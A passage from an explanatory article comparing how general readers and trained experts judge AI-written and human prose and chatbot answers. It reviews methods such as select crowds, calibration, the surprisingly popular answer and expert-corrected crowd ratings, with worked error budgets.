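|---|---|---|
| 68 business students | Film synopses by average writers | 57.6% |
| 10 literature students | Stories by writing students | 23.0% |
| 6 literary experts | Film synopses by the novelist Patricio Pron | 13.1% |
| 7 critics and writers | Stories from *The New Yorker* | 2.2% |

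This range can't all be attributed to expertise, because the human writing compared with AI also gets stronger from the top of the table to the bottom. The business students never saw the *New Yorker* stories, and might well have preferred them to AI writing too.

The reader types have the same weakness. If every story in a dataset has sentences of similar length, sentence length can't help predict anyone's favourite. People who read the same stories may therefore end up with similar profiles for reasons unrelated to expertise. The literature students split between the two groups, as one would expect of people with intermediate training, but they also had their own set of stories. The two types plausibly describe how readers differ, but testing this would require experts and non-experts to judge the same texts, as they did in the experiment with imitations.

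### Missed flaws or different values

General readers may prefer AI prose because they miss its flaws, or because they value different things. Pointing out the flaws should change their choices in the first case but not in the second.

The reasons readers gave for their choices mostly support the idea that general readers and trained judges value different things. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers praised writing that flowed well, was organised or was easy to follow. Trained judges wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words against general readers' 79, and discussed narrative voice, imagery and characters' inner lives. In one pair, a trained judge praised an excerpt for its idiosyncratic narrator, while a general reader noticed the same voice but counted it as a fault, finding the excerpt too conversational and hard to follow. Another general reader complained about unbearably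 long sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was known for writing long sentences.

The researchers picked these examples, so they may not be typical. The form also listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness for all readers to consider, and defined coherence as how well ideas flow together. General readers who rewarded flow were following the instructions, while trained readers may have been using different criteria, as professionals perhaps did at the Adelaide Fringe.

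The vote shares are also evidence that missed flaws don't fully explain general readers' preference for AI writing. Trained readers chose prompted AI for quality 27% of the time. If general readers had the same taste but many saw no difference and guessed, their share would fall between 27% and the 50% expected from guessing. It was 57%, and 62% for GPT-4o. Something about the AI excerpts must have attracted general readers, and their comments suggest it was smoothness and clarity.

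Missed flaws better explain the results on stylistic fidelity. Taste matters less when readers can see the original passage and have to decide which imitation is closer to it. Trained readers chose the human imitation over prompted AI 71% of the time and agreed fairly well with one another, while general readers were split almost evenly, apparently because they missed differences that the trained readers could see. General readers' answers may also reflect which excerpt they liked, since their judgements of quality and fidelity correlated at 0.52. They did notice style to some extent, because they chose AI 80% of the time when fine-tuning made its imitations much closer to the originals.

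The agreement within each group, measured by a version of kappa for more than two raters, seems at first to undermine both explanations.

| | Trained readers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted AI | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| Fidelity, prompted AI | 0.58 | 0.10 |
| Quality, fine-tuned AI | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| Fidelity, fine-tuned AI | 0.54 | 0.26 |

A kappa of 0.08 means that two general readers picked the same excerpt about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. We would expect this if many of them saw little difference between the excerpts and guessed. Such low agreement rules out a strong alternative standard shared by all general readers, but it could also arise if each reader wanted something different from a story, which is why Chakrabarty and colleagues expected it.

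As with the students who rated short poems, the group can still have a fairly stable collective opinion. If kappa approximates the reliability of one reader, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.62 for the 19 general readers who judged each prompted pair on quality, and 0.68 for the three trained readers. These values are similar, so noise among the general readers is not the main reason the two panels disagreed.

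The trained readers may have agreed partly because they shared habits from writing workshops, where the writers of the human excerpts had also trained. The fine-tuning results weaken this objection, because the same readers preferred the fine-tuned AI's writing to their peers' work. In interviews after the study, one trained reader said they had looked "primarily for just readability", which general readers also tended to reward.

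The evidence suggests that general readers missed some stylistic differences and also liked smooth, clear prose more than trained readers did. The experiment can't show how much each contributed to the disagreement. Researchers could test this by marking the clichés in some excerpts before general readers choose, and seeing how many more pick the human version.

### Public votes on chatbot answers

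A flaw in a chatbot's answer to a factual question can be an error instead of a matter of taste. The best-known collection of public votes on such answers comes from Chatbot Arena, a free website. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that a visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

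The site's founders reported in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) that they had collected over 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users and that the votes were highly consistent with expert evaluations. They ranked the models with a method that gives each one a strength. If model A has strength a and model B has strength b, the chance that A wins a vote is

a / (a + b)

so a model with twice its rival's strength should win two votes in three. The calculation relies on the votes alone, so if voters share a liking for confident or well-formatted answers, every model that writes that way will gain strength.

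Surge AI, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the subject, gives examples of voters rewarding mistakes. In one, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, which the voter apparently didn't check. Because the examples are hand-picked, they don't show how common such votes are or refute the founders' claim of overall consistency.

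The public's standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* argues that voters have become more demanding. Many models on the site are fixed versions, so if voters judge the same version more harshly a year later, the model hasn't got worse. But they may be judging it more harshly because its rivals have improved or because they are asking harder questions.

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to 30 health questions from an online forum. Everyone rated all 90 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them, so neither the raters' choice of answers nor a chatbot's reputation could distort the results. But the physicians rated qualities such as accuracy, completeness and potential harm, while the laypeople rated how understandable, trustworthy and easy to act on the answers were. Their scores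 could therefore differ as easily because of the qualities they rated as because physicians and laypeople judge differently.

*Can "AI" Be a Doctor?* (2026) reports the most striking gap. On one set of medical questions, experts gave physicians' answers 5.00 on each of three measures, while patients gave them only 2.50, 2.10 and 2.30. Taken literally, the gap is at least 2.5 points, more than three times the one between amateurs and professionals in Adelaide. However, the experts' scores had a standard deviation of zero. Real raters almost never agree so perfectly, so the 5.00 may be a fixed reference point against which the study compared the AI answers. If so, the patients' low scores still suggest that they were dissatisfied with the physicians' answers, but the size of the gap means very little.

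## Choosing, weighting and combining raters

If general readers share a liking for smooth AI prose, recruiting more of them won't reproduce trained writers' judgement. Researchers can instead recruit different people, count only some of the ratings or adjust the ratings afterwards. Each method addresses only some causes of disagreement.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What it can reduce |
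|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-experts | Ratings from people with some experience | A plain average | Random and shared error |
| Calibration | Examples that experts have already scored | Ratings closer to the experts' scale | Offset and shared error |
| Select crowd | Each rater's past accuracy | The average of the few best raters | Errors from the weakest raters |
| Surprisingly popular answer | People's answers and their guesses about others' answers | One verdict, sometimes the minority's | Shared error that a minority can see through |
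| Predicting an expert | Forecasts for all items and an expert's ratings of a few | An estimated expert rating for each item | Different readings of the question |
| Corrected crowd | Crowd ratings of all items and expert ratings of a sample | Adjusted crowd ratings | Mainly the offset |

### Raters with some experience

The talented high-school writers who came close to the experts were a very select group. In *Do Gifted Student Writers and Creative Writing Experts Rate Creativity the Same*, Kaufman, Gentile and Baer recruited eight of them from a New Jersey creative-writing programme that accepts 10% of applicants. The students and 13 experts rated the creativity of 27 stories and 28 poems by eighth graders (aged about 13 or 14) on a scale from 1 to 6, using their own idea of creativity.

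| Students compared with | Poems | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Four published writers | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Four teachers | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Five psychologists | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| All 13 experts | 0.78 | 0.77 |

Most of the remaining disagreement was noise in the ratings. The students' ratings had a reliability of 0.82 for poems and 0.74 for stories, and the experts' had 0.88 for both. Correcting for this unreliability raises the students' correlations with all 13 experts to about 0.92 for poems and 0.95 for stories. With only 28 poems, the 95% confidence interval for the uncorrected poem correlation of 0.78 runs from about 0.57 to 0.89, but its lower end is still far above the correlation of 0.216 between ordinary college students and poets.

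By the Spearman-Brown formula, one student's ratings of poems also had a reliability of about 0.36, the same as one expert's and three times that of an ordinary college student in the earlier study. The poems may explain part of the difference between the two groups of students, because schoolchildren's poems may vary more in quality than three-line poems by undergraduates.

Kaufman and colleagues warn against assuming that less talented student writers would do as well. They also point out that someone who recognises a good story may not be able to explain how to improve a weak one.

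Kaufman and Baer see quasi-experts as a compromise between rigour and cost. Besides the studies of stories and films, they cite a NASA project from 2001–2002 in which amateur astronomers marked craters on photographs of Mars. The amateurs' averaged coordinates matched expert scientists' findings. But finding a crater is closer to a trivial question than judging a poem is. Experience also has to be in the right field. The psychologists who rated girls' collages knew about children but not art, and agreed only moderately with the artists.

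How closely substitute raters must match experts depends on how the ratings will be used. Kaufman and Baer think the correlation of 0.71 between ordinary students and experts on short stories might be good enough to compare two ways of teaching writing, but not to make important decisions about individual students. When comparing teaching methods, errors on individual stories can cancel out. If substitute raters' scores correlate with the experts' at r, the study needs about 1/r² times as many stories to detect the same difference between methods, which is about twice as many at 0.71 and 21 times as many at 0.216.

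This works only if the substitutes' errors are unrelated to the teaching method. If one method made students write longer stories and the raters rewarded length, rating more stories would only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Learning from scored examples

People without the right experience may need only a few examples to learn the experts' standard. In *Note on Consensual Assessment Technique in Creativity Research* (2005), Dollinger and Shafran showed five psychologists 16 drawings from an earlier study, ranging from weak to strong, before asking them to rate drawings by university students. The psychologists' average ratings correlated at 0.91 with those of five artists.

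Kaufman and Baer add that the psychologists also saw experts' scores for the examples. They give correlations of 0.87 for the quality of the drawings and 0.90 for their overall creativity. They report 20 drawings, but this is probably a mistake, because the study's abstract mentions 200 students and 20 ratings, which would fit ten judges each giving two kinds of rating. With 200 drawings, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.91 runs from about 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.78 to 0.96 with 20.

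Scored examples can correct an offset because raters see what deserves a 2 or a 5. They can also reduce shared error by showing what experts value, much as a rubric does in words. The study had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show how much the examples helped.

Dollinger and Shafran recommend calibration for repeated studies that use the same drawing task and similar participants, but not for studies of people with artistic training. Kaufman and Baer doubt that training on poems would help people judge short stories, let alone art. If every new task needs its own expert-scored examples, calibration saves money only when there are many items of the same kind. Raters also learn any errors that the experts share.

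### Select crowds

A plain average gives the worst judge as much weight as the best, while relying on the best judge alone gives up the benefits of averaging. A compromise is to rank the judges by past accuracy and average the top few, who are called a *select crowd*. Mannes, Soll and Larrick, in *The Wisdom of Small Crowds*, recommend using three to six judges.

Sung Won Sohn's forecasts illustrate the risk of relying on one person. He was the most accurate of about 50 economists at forecasting several indicators in the second half of 2005, but in the next half-year his forecasts ranked 34th for economic growth and 32nd for inflation.

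Mannes and colleagues tested select crowds on about 31,700 estimates of quantities such as distances and prices, and on about 28,000 forecasts by professional economists. Select crowds of three to six judges consistently did better than the top-ranked judge and at least as well as the whole panel.

The model of shared and random error shows what a select crowd gains and risks. Suppose a panel of 50 has a shared error of 1 and a random variance of 4, while its five best members have a shared error of 0.6 and a random variance of 3.

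| Who is averaged | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| All 50 judges | 1 + 4/50 = 1.08 |
| The five best judges | 0.36 + 3/5 = 0.96 |
| Five ordinary judges with lucky records | 1 + 4/5 = 1.80 |
| One ordinary judge with a lucky record | 1 + 4 = 5.00 |

Choosing five judges by their records helps a little if the records reflect skill and hurts considerably if they reflect luck. Choosing only one judge is much worse if that judge's record reflects luck.

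Every question in these tests had a correct answer, so researchers could score each judge's accuracy. A film critic's score depends on the measure used. The critic who best predicts ticket sales may be poor at predicting awards, and being good at either doesn't show that viewers will enjoy that critic's favourites. If researchers score judges by how closely they agree with the panel's average, they will select its most conventional members. Weighting workers by their consistency failed for the bracket designs because people who agreed with one another could still be wrong.

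An adviser's track record is easier to define when the aim is to predict one person's enjoyment. It is how closely the adviser's past ratings matched that person's. The Bordeaux recommendation system used this measure to choose among critics and amateurs.

Short track records are unreliable even with an agreed yardstick. Suppose the true correlation with the yardstick is 0.5 for one reviewer's ratings and 0.3 for another's. The weaker reviewer will have the better record about 25% of the time after 20 items, and about 5% of the time after 100.

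Raters' experience is easier to check than their accuracy, but it can be a poor guide. Görzen (2019), in *Essays on Crowd-based Idea Evaluation*, compared online workers' and experts' ratings of business ideas for perfume. The workers' ratings differed from the experts' both on average and in how they rated the ideas relative to one another. Experienced workers came no closer to the experts than other workers did, but they were more confident, even when they differed from the experts.

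Even so, Görzen reports that methods based on raters' confidence did better than simple averaging, both for these ideas and for general-knowledge questions. Confidence must have been somewhat informative, even though experience made raters more confident without making them more accurate.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Weighting by confidence doesn't help when a mistaken majority is as sure as a better-informed minority. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) give the example of asking whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people wrongly say yes, probably because they know it is a large, historic city. People who know the capital is Harrisburg say no and expect most others to get it wrong.

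The *surprisingly popular* method asks people for their own answer and for the percentage of others they expect to say yes. It then picks whichever answer gets more votes than people predicted.

Suppose 60% of people say yes if the right answer is no, and 90% say yes if the right answer is yes. Everyone knows these percentages and at first considers both answers equally likely. A person's own inclination is then evidence about which answer is right:

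- Someone inclined to say yes puts the chance that yes is right at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. This person expects a yes vote of 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78%.
- Someone inclined to say no puts that chance at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.4), or 20%, and expects a yes vote of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

| | If no is right | If yes is right |
|---|---|---|
| Actual yes vote | 60% | 90% |
| Average predicted yes vote | 73% | 77% |
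| Majority verdict | Yes | Yes |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

The majority says yes in both cases, but the surprisingly popular answer is right both times.

Across 490 questions, the method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. It cut errors by 48% on state capitals but only 14% on general knowledge, where online workers mostly predicted nearly even splits. Such predictions carry little information and move the result towards the majority's answer. The method also can't help if nobody in the crowd has the relevant knowledge.

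The test closest to judging taste used pictures of 90 twentieth-century artworks. Twenty art professionals and 20 graduate students without art training guessed each work's market price. Most guesses were low, perhaps because people know that expensive art is rare. An average professional had a 30% chance of pricing a $100,000 work above $30,000, but a majority of the professionals did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method needed only about 25% of votes to choose the higher price, which removed the bias toward low prices.

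However, a high price doesn't mean that an artwork is good. Participants also gave each work a thumbs up or down and predicted how many others would like it, but Prelec and colleagues did not use those answers. They suggest using the method for panel decisions about artistic merit, though they did not test it on ratings of taste or quality.

The method may not suit pure matters of taste. Suppose 20% of a town would enjoy an experimental opera, but people expect only 10% to enjoy it. "I would enjoy it" is then the surprisingly popular answer, even though most people would not. People have misjudged their neighbours' tastes, but the minority doesn't necessarily know anything the majority has missed. The method might work better for a substantive question, such as whether a poem's form is original, if people who know poetry also know how most others will answer.

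### Predicting an expert's judgement

When a form asks about "quality", some people rate merit and others rate their own enjoyment. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking people to predict the score a particular expert would give. The expert rates a random sample of the items, while the crowd predicts the scores of all of them. If people earn more for accurate predictions and don't know which items the expert will rate, they have a reason to take every item seriously.

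A 2019 experiment tested this with factual claims. Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher who checks claims in books, chose ten from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that Britain had a more favourable legal climate for industry than continental Europe. She spent three minutes on an initial estimate for each claim, and forecasters predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. She then spent six hours on eight randomly chosen claims.

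The organisers recruited 19 forecasters, mostly through a forecasting mailing list, and later ran a similar experiment with online workers. They scored predictions logarithmically, with 0 as a perfect score. The 19 forecasters' combined predictions averaged about −0.5, roughly the score for being 70% confident in something that proves true. The online workers and Van Nostrand's own initial estimates both scored about −4, similar to the score for giving a 5% chance to something that then happens.

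The online workers were at a disadvantage because they spent less time on the task, used simpler forecasts and didn't know whose conclusions they were predicting. The experiment was also small, so it is weak evidence about online workers in general.

The 19 forecasters provided about 87% as much value as Van Nostrand's research but cost about 20% more per claim, so they provided about 73% as much value per dollar. The organisers measured value by how much the forecasters improved on her initial estimates. Despite the higher cost, the method could save an expert's time.

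A smaller group might be cheaper, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions. But the first person to make a prediction on most claims was one of the best forecasters, so two or three typical forecasters might not do as well.

The forecasters may also have influenced the conclusions they were predicting. Before deciding, Van Nostrand read the evidence they had collected, though the organisers had removed their predictions and opinions.

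Even perfect predictions would reproduce the expert's errors. A forecaster who knows that Van Nostrand will get a claim wrong earns more by predicting her mistake than by giving the right answer. The organisers' calculation of value assumed that she was unbiased. She was highly consistent when she returned to the claims later, but that does not show that her judgements were correct.

The organisers suggested using several evaluators, which would average out one person's errors but not errors they all share. They also suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions. Someone who can predict an expert's view accurately and still disagrees may know something the expert doesn't.

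Forecasters can predict a group's opinion in the same way. In *Predicting the Value of Small Altruistic Projects*, Sempere (2020) asked forecasters to predict how many upvotes small charitable projects would receive. They could partly tell which projects would be more popular, but their predictions were too high. Knowing the actual upvote counts for a sample of projects could help correct this. However, upvotes measure a community's approval, not how much good a project does.

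### Correcting a crowd with a few expert ratings

Expert ratings of a sample can also correct crowd ratings that express the workers' own opinions. In *HybridEval*, Mesbah, Arous and colleagues (2023) tried this with 281 proposals for helping dementia carers, improving people's finances and adopting renewable energy. They had 49 online workers rate the proposals from 1 to 5 on desirability, feasibility, viability and overall appeal, with two or three workers per proposal. Two designers served as the experts and rated all the proposals.

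The workers tended to be more generous than the experts. The researchers' system used the available expert ratings to estimate each worker's bias and reliability. It also learned to predict ratings from the proposals' text. With expert ratings for 20% of the energy proposals, it did about as well as a text-only system did with expert ratings for 60%.

Simply adding the workers' average ratings to the training data could give worse predictions than using expert ratings alone. Even the full system's predictions typically differed from the experts' ratings by about a point. The workers' plain averages did well on feasibility, although earlier studies had found that crowds underestimate costs.

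Another way to combine the groups is to let the crowd reject the weakest ideas before experts judge the rest. Görzen cites evidence that crowds are better at finding the worst ideas than the best. This could save a lot of work in a contest such as Google's, which drew about 150,000 ideas and needed 3,000 employees to evaluate them. But the crowd may reject a good idea, which the experts would then never see. Combining the two groups' ratings, as in the recommendations for Bordeaux, avoids this but requires both groups to rate the items.

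### A worked budget

Suppose a company has 200 ideas and $2,000 to spend on rating them. A worker charges $1 per idea, which is what Mesbah and colleagues paid for a task of about eight minutes, and an expert charges $10. The other numbers are invented. Ratings are measured against expert consensus, so the experts have no offset or shared error. Their random variance is 1. The workers have a random variance of 4, a shared error of 0.6 and an offset of 0.8 points.

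The company can pay for one expert per idea, ten workers per idea, or nine workers per idea plus an expert rating for each of 20 randomly chosen ideas. Under the third plan, it calculates how much higher the workers rate those 20 ideas than the experts do, on average, and subtracts that amount from all the workers' scores.

| | Experts only | Crowd only | Corrected crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spent on experts | $2,000 | $0 | $200 |
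| Spent on workers | $0 | $2,000 | $1,800 |
| Squared offset | 0 | 0.64 | 0.09 |
| Squared shared error | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Random error | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| **Total squared error** | **1.00** | **1.40** | **0.89** |
| Error that affects ranking | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| **Total with a $4,000 budget** | **0.50** | **1.20** | **0.65** |

The correction leaves an error of 0.09 because 20 ideas give only an estimate of the offset. On each idea, the difference between nine workers' average and one expert's rating has a variance of 0.36 + 4/9 + 1, or about 1.80. Dividing by 20 gives 0.09.

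With $2,000, the corrected crowd gives the most accurate scores. If the company only needs a ranking, the offset doesn't matter and the uncorrected crowd does slightly better because it has more workers. With $4,000, the company can afford two experts per idea. The experts then give the most accurate scores and the best ranking, because extra workers don't reduce the crowd's shared error.

In practice, the company wouldn't know the size of the crowd's shared error in advance, and it couldn't estimate it reliably from 20 expert ratings. The variance of the differences would be 1.80 with a shared error of 0.6 and 1.44 without one. With 20 ideas, chance would typically shift the measured variance by about 0.6, which is more than the 0.36 gap. Having an expert rate all 200 ideas would reduce that shift to about 0.2, but it would use up the $2,000.
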